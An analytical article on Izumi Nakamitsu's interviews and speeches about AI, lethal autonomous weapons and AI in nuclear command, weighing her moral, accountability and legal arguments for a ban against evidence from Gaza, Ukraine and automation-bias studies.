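# Izumi Nakamitsu's interviews and public talks on AI and disarmament

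## Nakamitsu's office and the record of her interviews and talks

Izumi Nakamitsu is a Japanese United Nations official who has been its High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since May 2017. She heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General and reports to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. Her remit ranges from nuclear weapons to small arms, and artificial intelligence (AI) is only one part of it. She has spoken repeatedly to audiences outside diplomacy about how AI affects weapons and war and what rules she thinks it needs.

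### Career and mandate

Nakamitsu came to disarmament from humanitarian and peacekeeping work. Early in her career she worked for the UN refugee agency, including in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq, and sat on Kofi Annan's UN reform team. She spent 1998 to 2004 at the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance in Stockholm, then three years as professor of international relations at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. From 2008 she held senior posts in the UN's peacekeeping department, and from 2014 she ran the crisis response unit of the UN Development Programme. Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs* outlines this career at the start of its interview with her, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019). None of these jobs was mainly about weapons. She told the Japanese foreign-policy journal *Gaiko* (外交), in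 *「ドアを開ける」ように軍縮を進展させよう* (2017), that she had pointed this out to Guterres when he offered her the post. He answered that the office already had experts and that its head needed political judgement and negotiating skill.

Her post gives her little formal power; in practice she can advise, convene and speak. When UN News asked her in 2017 how she would handle such a political subject, she said her role was to build bridges between governments, advise them on substance and help them find their own solutions (*“Disarmament matters in times of crisis,” stresses new High Representative*). UN staff can also draft reports that governments request from the Secretary-General, such as the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which the General Assembly requested by resolution and which summarises states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions".

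Nakamitsu cannot vote, negotiate on a state's behalf, or make a government attend talks. When the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, she said that attendance was each state's own decision and that there was "nothing we can say about it". Her staff could only advise the states in the room to leave the door open for the others. Seven years later, in Envoy Magazine's *Navigating the Future of Warfare*, she said that companies and academics may contribute to UN discussions, but "decision making always rests with the governments". Her calls for a treaty therefore have no legal effect. They are attempts to persuade governments and the publics that might press them.

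### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon system is usually described as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition, and the examples in UNODA's *What are LAWS?* suggest why agreement is hard. An antipersonnel mine has an autonomous function because a trigger mechanism sets it off after someone has laid it. Some missile defence and sentry systems detect and engage targets on their own. Loitering munitions, which first appeared in the 1980s, wait around a set area and attack once an operator or an onboard sensor locates a target. Whether such a munition counts as autonomous seems to depend on whether the operator or the sensor locates the target. A definition that included all of these weapons would cover some that many armies have owned for decades, while a very narrow one might cover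 hardly any weapons in service.

The UN usually calls autonomous weapons that can kill "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners call them "killer robots". Military AI is a different category that covers any military use of artificial intelligence, and Nakamitsu corrected her interviewer at *Envoy* on this distinction. She said AI can make a weapon autonomous, but some weapons, such as mines, are autonomous without it. Most military AI is not a weapon, and her examples were intelligence analysis, logistics and supply chains.

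Some military uses of AI come close to being autonomous weapons. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, draws on a June 2025 report by the Secretary-General to describe software that recommends targets for strikes and databases that link individuals to armed groups. If a person still orders the attack, such software is not an autonomous weapon, however heavily the person relies on it, so a treaty confined to LAWS could fail to cover it. Governments have therefore discussed military AI more broadly elsewhere, notably at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. In her interviews, Nakamitsu asks for a treaty on LAWS, but for military AI in general she asks for "responsible behavior" from design through to use.

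### The law that already applies, and the forum for new law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon, computerized or not. Two of its duties come up often in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to direct attacks only at fighters. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to UNRIC's explainer, AI can undermine distinction because a database built on biased or incomplete records may label the wrong person a fighter. It can also undermine proportionality, because commanders who defer too readily to a machine's recommendation may never properly weigh the harm to civilians. Nakamitsu says in *Envoy* that existing law binds the users of these systems but leaves "gray zones".

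States have tried to fill them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons thought to cause needless suffering to combatants or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in protocols attached to the convention, one of which outlaws blinding laser weapons, and a state is bound only by the protocols it joins. An agreement on LAWS would probably take the form of another protocol. CCW members have discussed the subject since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal group of governmental experts. Nakamitsu explained to *Envoy* in 2024 that the group had a mandate only to discuss LAWS, and that this would have to be changed before the group could negotiate.

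That is difficult because the CCW decides by consensus. A proposal fails without a vote if any state present objects, though not every state has to be in favour for it to pass. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance, so a government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can stop negotiations from opening. The states with most reason to object are also those with the most advanced weapons. When the CCW's members met for their five-yearly review conference in November 2026, NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as resisting binding controls. Russia's opposition softened the final agreement, according to the AP report in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

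The rule is only part of the difficulty. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an academic article on why regulation within the CCW is so hard, points to the military value of autonomy, which states are reluctant to give up while arms control in general is in decline, and to the need for new diplomatic language. Changing the voting procedure would not solve either problem.

The obvious way around a veto is the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. Officials from 96 countries attended its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). But countries that object to a treaty may stay out of the talks. The Assembly mandated negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty over the objections of the nuclear powers, which then stayed out. Nakamitsu had watched this happen in her first months in office. She had also met the opposite problem in Geneva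 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body that also works by consensus and had by then produced no concrete result since 1996.

### The interviews and talks

Interviews make up a small part of what Nakamitsu says in public. UNODA's index of High Representatives' statements lists 466 from 2018 to 2024, mostly addressed to people who already know the field. The interviews are useful because interviewers can ask naive or awkward questions, and she has to answer in ordinary language.

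UN outlets cover her views most widely and least critically. In the 2017 *UN News* interview, she discusses AI in a few sentences, as one of the "frontier issues" that interested her and Guterres. In June 2025, *UN News* published a feature by Conor Lennon entirely about AI, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, which quotes her among other speakers. She spoke in June 2017 at the first summit of AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, which has also published an essay under her name. In the essay, she presents the CCW as one place where governments can discuss AI with outsiders, and gives as much attention to sharing AI's benefits as to its dangers.

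The Columbia interview, from December 2018, is her fullest early statement. Its six questions range from a possible "algorithm-driven arms race" to the protests by Google employees against the company's work for the Pentagon, and the journal printed her answers at length. Think tanks have published less text. Carnegie India released a podcast in December 2023, Bhandari and Nakamitsu's *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology*, with a paragraph of editors' notes. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) filmed a conversation with her in spring 2026. UNODA's written account of it, *"At a Time of Nuclear Uncertainty", an interview with Izumi Nakamitsu*, mentions emerging technologies only as one of several strains on arms control.

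The most valuable press item is *Envoy*'s long interview from autumn 2024, because the interviewer challenged her, asking for example whether responsibility alone could be enough given how it had worked out with nuclear weapons. Other press items need more care. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported her concerns about AI weapons in May 2024, but the English version in Times News (2024) is a retelling of that report. It describes her as expressing "her crisis" over such weapons, which looks like a clumsy translation of a Japanese phrase for a sense of alarm, so the article is better evidence of her topic than of her wording. *Newsweek Japan* and the AP have also carried her views, though some press items require registration.

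Among her many conference speeches, *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025) deserves a place beside the interviews. She gave it in New York on 16 October 2025 to diplomats following the REAIM process, and UNODA published it as delivered. For other speeches, the office has posted little more than a notice. Its entry for *Izumi Nakamitsu’s video message to the 147th Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2023), from October 2023, on LAWS and AI, contains only a title and a date.

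Many of her interviews barely discuss AI. Yoshida's *UN on Nuclear Disarmament and the Ban Treaty* (2018) covers the two subjects in its title, and a May 2023 conversation with Economist Impact was about nuclear risk. Jiji Press' *U.N. Official Calls for Concessions at NPT Review Meeting* (2026) concerns only the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This interview and the JIIA one, both from spring 2026, therefore provide little evidence of her thinking on AI.

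| Date | Outlet or occasion | Audience | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2017 | *Gaiko* | Japanese foreign-policy readers | Full interview, in Japanese |
| Mid-2017 | UN News | General public | Full interview |
| December 2018 | *Journal of International Affairs* | Students and scholars | Full interview |
| December 2023 | Carnegie India | Policy podcast listeners | Audio, editors' notes |
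| May 2024 | NHK, via Times News | General public | Second-hand summary |
| Autumn 2024 | Envoy Magazine | Magazine readers | Full interview |
| June 2025 | UN News, by Lennon | General public | Quotations in a feature |
| October 2025 | REAIM commission launch | Diplomats | Text as delivered |
| Spring 2026 | JIIA, via UNODA | Foreign-policy audience | Video, short summary; mainly nuclear |
| April 2026 | Jiji Press | News readers | Report with quotations; nuclear only |

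### Her own judgement and the UN's position

Nakamitsu usually speaks for an institution with a settled position. According to UNODA, Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018 and has asked for a prohibition. In 2023 he recommended a treaty by 2026 that would ban systems that work without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. He was still urging states towards a binding instrument when the Geneva conference opened in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

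Nakamitsu often signals that she is repeating this line. In Lennon's feature she ends the case for a legal ban with "That's the United Nations position". In *Envoy* she uses "as the Secretary-General has been saying" and "what we, as the UN, advocate". At Columbia she went further and separated Guterres's position from her own view. She said that he had taken "a very strong position", that several states shared it, and that there were "of course other views". Her own view was cautious: she remained hopeful that humans could keep control over the use of force.

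Her personal judgement shows most clearly in forecasts, where she has no official line to repeat. When *Envoy*'s interviewer asked whether the treaty Guterres wanted by 2026 might not arrive in time, she said "Probably not." No Secretary-General's report would have said this so bluntly. Her own view is harder to identify when she states the official one without attributing it to anyone. She may well believe it, but an official in her post would say the same either way, so such a sentence is best read as the UN's position unless she adds a reason or an emphasis of her own.

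Editors blur the distinction further. *Envoy* opens with a list of what Nakamitsu "suggests", including a binding treaty on LAWS, but in the interview she attributes that demand to Guterres. Carnegie India's notes include the argument that regulation can speed up innovation, but don't indicate whether she made it, her host did, or they reached it together.

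## How she explains the technology and its risks

Nakamitsu explains AI as a generalist who learned the subject on the job. In AI for Good's *Making sure AI is harnessed for good*, an essay she wrote a year into her post, she admits that she was not "well-versed in the nuances of AI" when she started, and says she first saw what was at stake at the AI for Good summit of June 2017. Later in 2018 she told Columbia's journal "I am not a technologist". Her explanations should therefore be judged as a well-briefed official's simplifications. Most of them hold up, but she is less reliable on the details of particular systems, and she states a still-disputed claim about nuclear decision time as fact.

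She also uses historical examples. The 2018 essay opens with dynamite and the airplane, and in *The Role of Emerging Technologies in Military Conflicts* (2019) she uses the carnage of the First World War to show what happens when weapons develop faster than the rules on their use. These examples support her case for rules, but they don't explain how AI works.

### Electricity, autonomy and drones

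Nakamitsu explains AI most concisely in her 2024 interview with Envoy Magazine, where she calls it "an enabling technology – like electricity". Electricity has no military purpose of its own, yet armies use it for radar, radios and lighting. Similarly, one set of AI techniques can help to manage spare parts, read satellite photographs or steer a missile. The comparison also suggests regulating the uses of AI rather than banning it, since a government cannot sensibly ban electricity but can regulate what people connect to it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* draws the same parallel but adds a drawback that electricity does not have. Software that lightens people's mental load also tempts them to hand over judgement, even though it can give plausible wrong answers. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

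She is right that a weapon can be autonomous without AI, as a mine is. AI widens the range of targets a weapon could attack by itself, because it can recognise things that no simple rule describes, such as a truck half hidden under trees.

Drones are her main example. She describes them as cheap, readily available and remotely operated, and says that with AI they "can potentially become autonomous in identifying targets". In an ordinary attack drone, a pilot picks the target from a video feed. Onboard recognition software can pick it instead, so the drone can continue after jamming has cut its radio link. Her wording is careful, since a drone can identify a target without attacking it. It is also consistent with JIIA (2025), published a few months later, which said that most drones were still remotely controlled but that momentum towards autonomy was growing.

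### Ukraine, Libya and Gaza

Her battlefield examples are less precise. She told *Envoy* that video clips from Ukraine show drones "targeting and killing soldiers". The clips do show this, but not whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Remotely piloted drones can be deadly without AI. Lennon reports that Russian-operated drones killed more than 150 civilians in the Kherson region over several months. Some of the better-documented AI in Ukraine is not in weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists three Ukrainian programs, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that pool battlefield sensor data and give commanders recommendations.

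She says only that the fighting in Libya involved drones, which is true but rather understated. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the weapon had killed anyone while operating without that link.

She makes a factual slip when discussing Gaza. She said that Lavender, an Israeli military system, "is reported as an AI system which identifies the locations of Hamas operatives". According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups, so that the military can label them as targets. Separate software located the targets, according to the +972 Magazine (2024) investigation that revealed these systems. One such program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people and signalled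 when they had entered their family homes.

The difference matters because a locating tool that errs sends a bomb to the wrong place, while a rating tool that errs may lead the military to hit the person it intended without realizing that person is a civilian. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover relays press reports that Lavender marked 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%. If both figures are right and the rate applied throughout, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

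Sources disagree about how much human checking followed. The Israeli military calls such systems intelligence management tools for analysts, while Sylvia (2025) cites media reports of a perfunctory check lasting under a minute. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They also think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Nakamitsu sensibly hedged with "is reported as", but the reports themselves did not support her description.

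### Civilian technology, hacking and armed groups

Nakamitsu calls AI "dual use or multi-purpose", meaning that someone can turn a civilian product into a weapon or part of one. Software that finds cars in street photographs, for example, needs little more than new training images to find armoured vehicles. Project Maven, the Pentagon work that Google's employees protested against in 2018, applied commercial image recognition to drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, now helps American forces choose targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2025 Nakamitsu passed on the Secretary-General's request that states examine the "increasingly blurred lines" between civilian and military development. That description seems fair,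 but she leaves open how inspectors, who can count missiles, would check the use of a general-purpose model that looks the same whoever runs it.

Her explanation of hacking has improved. In 2018 she reasoned that AI-enhanced weapons could be open to interference "as with all networked devices", which is true but leaves out a weakness peculiar to AI. Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* points out that biased, incomplete or adversarial data can distort an AI system's output in unpredictable ways. An attacker may therefore be able to interfere with a system by feeding its sensors misleading data, without breaking into the computer. In her November 2025 Brussels speech, *The Disarmament Agenda*, she warned of "hacking or spoofing aimed at nuclear systems", and spoofing covers this use of misleading data.

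Nakamitsu told *Envoy* that African governments worry most about terrorists, rebels and criminal organisations getting autonomous weapons, and that diplomats had barely discussed what happens if such weapons become cheap. Noah Sylvia, quoted in RUSI's *AI and the Military*, calls it "certain" that such groups will acquire the technology, because much of it is open source. Anyone can copy a recognition program for almost nothing, without having to smuggle it across a border like a missile. Nakamitsu's point about cheap weapons may be her most underrated, since a treaty between states would do little to stop that copying.

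### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications are the people, procedures and equipment through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons and orders their use. They include early warning, where AI has an obvious use. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the data. The Pentagon has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, goes further, saying that AI is already being integrated without work under way on the safeguards.

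Nakamitsu gave *Envoy* two main reasons for alarm: "compressed decision-making time for human commanders" and the black box problem, meaning that "we don't know why AI reaches certain conclusions". Engineers train a machine-learning system instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a vast number of internal values until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can read the reason for an output off those values. A specialist quoted in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) says that even the designers may be unable to explain an output, "let alone correct it in real time".

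She does not spell out how the two problems combine, but the steps are easy to reconstruct:

1. During a crisis, satellites pick up what look like the heat plumes of several missiles.
2. Software that learned from missile tests and peacetime data classifies the signals as an attack. It may be wrong, because crisis data can look different, a gap that Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) counts among the key challenges. No state has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on.
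3. The duty officer receives a conclusion and a confidence score. The officer cannot find out which readings produced the conclusion, and so cannot tell a missile from a faulty sensor.
4. The obvious remedy is to wait for radar to confirm or contradict the warning. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine much less. After detection and reporting, the head of state may have only a few minutes.
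5. A leader who waits may lose the weapons on the ground if the warning is true. A leader who launches on a false warning has started a nuclear war.

Officials with enough time can check an unexplained warning by other means, and a clear explanation lets them dismiss a bad one quickly. When there is neither time nor an explanation, the leader has little to go on except the confidence level the machine reports.

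Something close to this happened without AI. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts how a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in 1983 at its highest confidence level. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack up the chain of command at once. He reported a malfunction instead, and he was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The system gave Petrov no explanation either. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Agahi thinks AI may lack this kind of political and military context. The case supports Nakamitsu's wish to keep people in charge, but it also suggests that opacity matters less than whether the person has independent grounds for doubt.

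Her argument about time is weaker. In Brussels she said without qualification that bringing AI into nuclear command "compresses decision-making timelines". But AI does not shorten a missile's flight time, and software that sorts data in seconds could leave leaders more time to think, so any compression has to be indirect. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A government that expects its rival to decide faster may also plan to decide faster itself. These effects are plausible, but they depend on how governments use the time they save, and Nakamitsu offers no evidence on that.

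She also leaves out the case for using AI. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or flag a failing sensor. These are serious benefits, since technical faults caused several past false alarms. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports the argument that a state afraid of losing its command system in a first strike can automate retaliation, as with the Soviet system known as Dead Hand. An article in War on the Rocks adds that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because leaders have limited their own ability to back down, though it concedes that computers malfunction. Nakamitsu could accept better warning software as long as a person still decides, but automatic retaliation is incompatible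 with her position.

### Whether the human really decides

She alternates between two versions of her proposed norm. She told *Envoy* she hoped all nuclear-armed states would agree that AI "should not be integrated into" nuclear command, control and communications, which would also rule out AI in early warning. Moments later she asked only that humans "always, always remain in charge of any decision making", and in Brussels she asked for just this narrower rule. Governments find it easier to accept. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). But the narrower rule permits the whole sequence above, because a human gives the order at the end of it.

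The usual worry is automation bias, meaning that the person who is supposed to decide will defer to the machine. Recent experiments give this worry less support than one might expect. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. They switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some of these people may have trusted their own first answer.

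*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants distrusted the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced their distrust. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this is a single study with clear limitations.

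These results count against the idea that officers accept whatever the screen shows without question, but they do not settle the nuclear case. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues measured bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. They excluded the rounds that hid one of these features because participants could not verify the advice by eye. A leader facing an unexplained missile warning is in the same position as participants in the excluded rounds. The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that some experiments found more reliance on machines under time pressure and others found less.

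Distrusting a system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Someone who always ignores opaque warnings, or always obeys them, is not exercising judgement.

So a human veto is worth having, as Petrov's was, but the person is only making a real decision if they have evidence from outside the system and time to wait for it. Specialists are moving towards this view. NTI (2025) reports concern among its advisers that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but insufficient. A researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI told IPS that states broadly agree on human control of nuclear decisions but not on how to define it or put it into practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls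 for security agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". Nakamitsu's own two arguments support the same conclusion, since a rule about who gives the order neither explains the warning nor allows more time. In her interviews and speeches, however, she has not gone beyond the principle of human control.

### The benefits she says people neglect

When *Envoy* asked how AI could reduce the human cost of weapons, Nakamitsu complained that "not enough is being discussed" about its positive uses and named two.

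The first is verification, or checking that states keep their arms control promises. Satellites now produce more images than analysts can study, and she argues that AI will read them faster and better than people, making it harder for states to hide military activity. She has made versions of this point since 2018, when she praised the work of the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. The idea is sound for anything visible from above, and *Out of the Loop Again* lists the identification of nuclear production sites and deployments among AI's possible benefits. The evidence is still mostly about what AI could do. An image can reveal a new missile silo but not how many warheads are in a bunker, and a government accused on the basis of an algorithm's analysis will ask how the algorithm produced that result, which the black box problem would make hard to explain.

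She also hopes that data analysis could reduce civilian casualties, for instance by helping to keep explosive weapons out of densely populated areas, provided "we actually have the political will" to use AI for that purpose. Shereshevsky agrees that AI may improve the ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but he sees a larger danger in the number of targets it could find. In his example, human analysts might find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could find fifty a day. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not strike everything. Without that limit, destruction can grow even if every strike is legal.

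Recent wars give her hope little support. Sylvia concludes from the available information that Israel has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting in Gaza, not to refine it. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System to attack thousands of targets in a short time. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. This evidence doesn't prove that AI made these wars deadlier than they would otherwise have been, and Shereshevsky treats that as an open question. But it does suggest that Nakamitsu was right to make the benefit conditional, because commanders can use the same software to spare civilians or to multiply targets.

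## Human control, accountability and the case for a ban

Nakamitsu makes three arguments against weapons that select whom to kill without human control: one moral, one about accountability and one legal. She has never set them out together, so this section gathers their premises from scattered remarks and supplies some that she leaves unstated.

An example helps to test them. A commander sends a drone to search farmland for two hours and strike any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile of an armoured troop carrier. Jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can view the drone's sensor feed. The drone finds a tractor pulling a trailer, classifies it as a troop carrier and strikes it, killing the driver.

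In July 2026, Russian operators programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three.

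### The moral argument

Nakamitsu gave the fullest version to Envoy Magazine, in an answer about nuclear weapons, though her wording covers any weapon:

1. A decision to kill someone calls for ethical judgement and for somebody to take responsibility. (She leaves this premise unstated.)
2. "Algorithms and data cannot embrace ethics or responsibilities themselves".
3. Delegating such a decision to an algorithm therefore crosses "a moral line".

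Guterres states the conclusion more bluntly, calling killing by machine "morally repugnant". He used the phrase again in May 2025, as UN News reported in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), and in July 2026. Nakamitsu attributes the phrase to him, saying in Lennon's feature that the Secretary-General "has always said" it of machines with "fully delegated power" to kill. She did not attribute the point about algorithms and ethics to him, and it is probably the closest she comes here to an argument of her own.

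Whether the commander has fully delegated the decision depends on who chose the target. The commander chose a kind of vehicle, a place and a period, and the drone then chose the tractor. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in the July attack "selected a target category, not a victim". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva expert group, made a similar distinction just before the group adopted its report in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that personnel who identify a particular formation have determined the target themselves. If they name only a class of objects and the system picks among them, the system can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon. By that test the drone chose the target, which fits Nakamitsu's argument well, since a commander who has never seen the tractor cannot have considered whether its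 driver should die.

Some people doubt that the machine's choice is what matters. The roboticist Ryan Gariepy, asked about the moral objection in FES's *Disarmament in Times of War*, answered that "it comes down to the concept of collateral damage". He said that machines have to some degree been making life-and-death decisions for years in places without civilians, and that the harder cases arise near civilians. On this view, the drone strike was wrong only because it hit a farmer, whereas by Nakamitsu's argument it would also have been wrong if the drone had correctly found a troop carrier and killed the soldiers inside.

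The more serious objection is that a machine might kill fewer people by mistake. Soldiers get tired, panic and act on emotion, as Lennon notes in summarising the case for autonomy, while recognition software keeps improving. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons already offer large humanitarian advantages, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Suppose that exhausted pilots would hit ten tractors in a thousand strikes and the drone only three. Seven more drivers would then die if the army insisted on pilots. Where jamming rules out a pilot, the army may instead use artillery shells, which have no means of distinguishing a tractor from a troop carrier.

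Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch disputes the facts, and told Lennon that machines easily mistake human targets and could take a wheelchair for a weapon. This is a good reason to distrust present systems, but engineers may fix such errors. Nakamitsu's argument does not depend on error rates, so better software would not refute it. But if machines killed fewer civilians than people do, she would have to explain why keeping the decision human is worth the additional deaths, and she has not done so in her interviews and talks. Her hope that AI can help armies avoid casualties suggests a compromise in which software advises and a person decides. This could work for a pilot with a video feed, but not for the jammed drone.

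### The accountability argument

"When it comes to war, someone has to be held accountable," Nakamitsu says at the end of Lennon's feature. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone dies unlawfully in war, a person must answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything, and punishing it would be pointless.
3. If a weapon picks its own targets, a court may be unable to trace the death to any person's choice.
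4. States should therefore prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

Nakamitsu states the first step herself and calls the last "an emerging agreement". The third step is the hard one. In the same article, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots presses it by asking whether the manufacturer or the programmer would be accountable.

The commander is the obvious person to blame for the tractor driver's death, but international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably and unobserved. A commander who knew that farmers were out harvesting would be easier to blame. The programmer may have trained the recognition software years earlier, without knowing where it would be used. Human Rights Watch (2025) sees "significant legal challenges" to holding programmers and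 developers responsible under civil law. The manufacturer can raise the same defences and also shield its software as a commercial secret. GIGA (2026), a briefing from a Hamburg research institute, calls accountability "murky" because it is spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

The state is missing from this list. The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the Geneva group, the GGE on LAWS, provides that states and individuals remain responsible throughout, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The driver's government could hold the attacking state responsible even if no court convicted anyone. The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore too broad, because the gap concerns only individual blame.

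Defenders of the existing rules deny even this narrower gap. They make a strong argument that commanders remain responsible for whatever they deploy. A commander who could foresee that the drone would attack tractors is to blame for the death, and one who could not is to blame for launching a weapon nobody understood. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that after a jammed mission, nobody can verify what the drone detected. This is partly a problem of evidence, which better records might reduce. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, supports requiring these weapons to be traceable and explainable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's point about intent is harder to answer, because launching a poorly understood weapon is reckless but does not show an intent to kill a farmer.

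The defenders seem right about who should be held responsible, but too confident that anyone would be held responsible under present law. States could close much of that gap without banning the weapon by making commanders liable for reckless deployment. Nakamitsu has not said why that would be insufficient.

### The legal argument and the two-tier approach

Nakamitsu presents the legal argument as the Secretary-General's. It starts from the rule that armies must use every weapon in accordance with IHL, and it then separates two groups:

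1. Some autonomous weapons "we already know cannot be used in accordance with existing IHL". A treaty should prohibit them.
2. Others can comply, at least in some conditions. The treaty should regulate them.

Under this two-tier approach, the drone's tier depends on where it flies. It might comply with the law over a desert front where every vehicle is military, but over farmland its commander may be unable to predict what it will hit. The December draft would have prohibited any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, so it could have allowed the drone over the desert and prohibited it over farmland.

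The Red Cross proposes a different ban. Larson (2026) reports in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that Laurent Gisel, a Red Cross official, named two categories to ban: weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that directly target people. Nakamitsu's moral and legal arguments lead to different conclusions about the second category. For example, a drone that reliably finds and kills soldiers on a battlefield with no civilians would be wrong under her moral argument, because an algorithm decides who dies, but her legal argument would only justify regulating it, because killing enemy soldiers is usually lawful.

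Fully autonomous weapons may already have been used against people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two combatants, and their Ukrainian maker said that AI had identified the targets. But Larson reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

The UN's statements contain the same mismatch. Guterres said in May 2025 that there was "no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world", which goes further than his two-tier proposal. In October 2025 Nakamitsu praised the "red lines" in the REAIM commission's report, one of which prohibits using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. That would ban the drone even over the desert, a difference she did not mention.

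#### What human control would require

The second tier relies on human control, and Nakamitsu has not said how much of it is enough. The December draft was more specific. Applied to the drone, its main measures would be these:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of letting the drone identify and attack targets.
- The commander limits the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.
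- The software cannot significantly change those limits by itself, even by learning during the flight.
- Someone can deactivate the drone in time, or it disables or destroys itself.
- The drone stays within a set perimeter and attacks only military objects.

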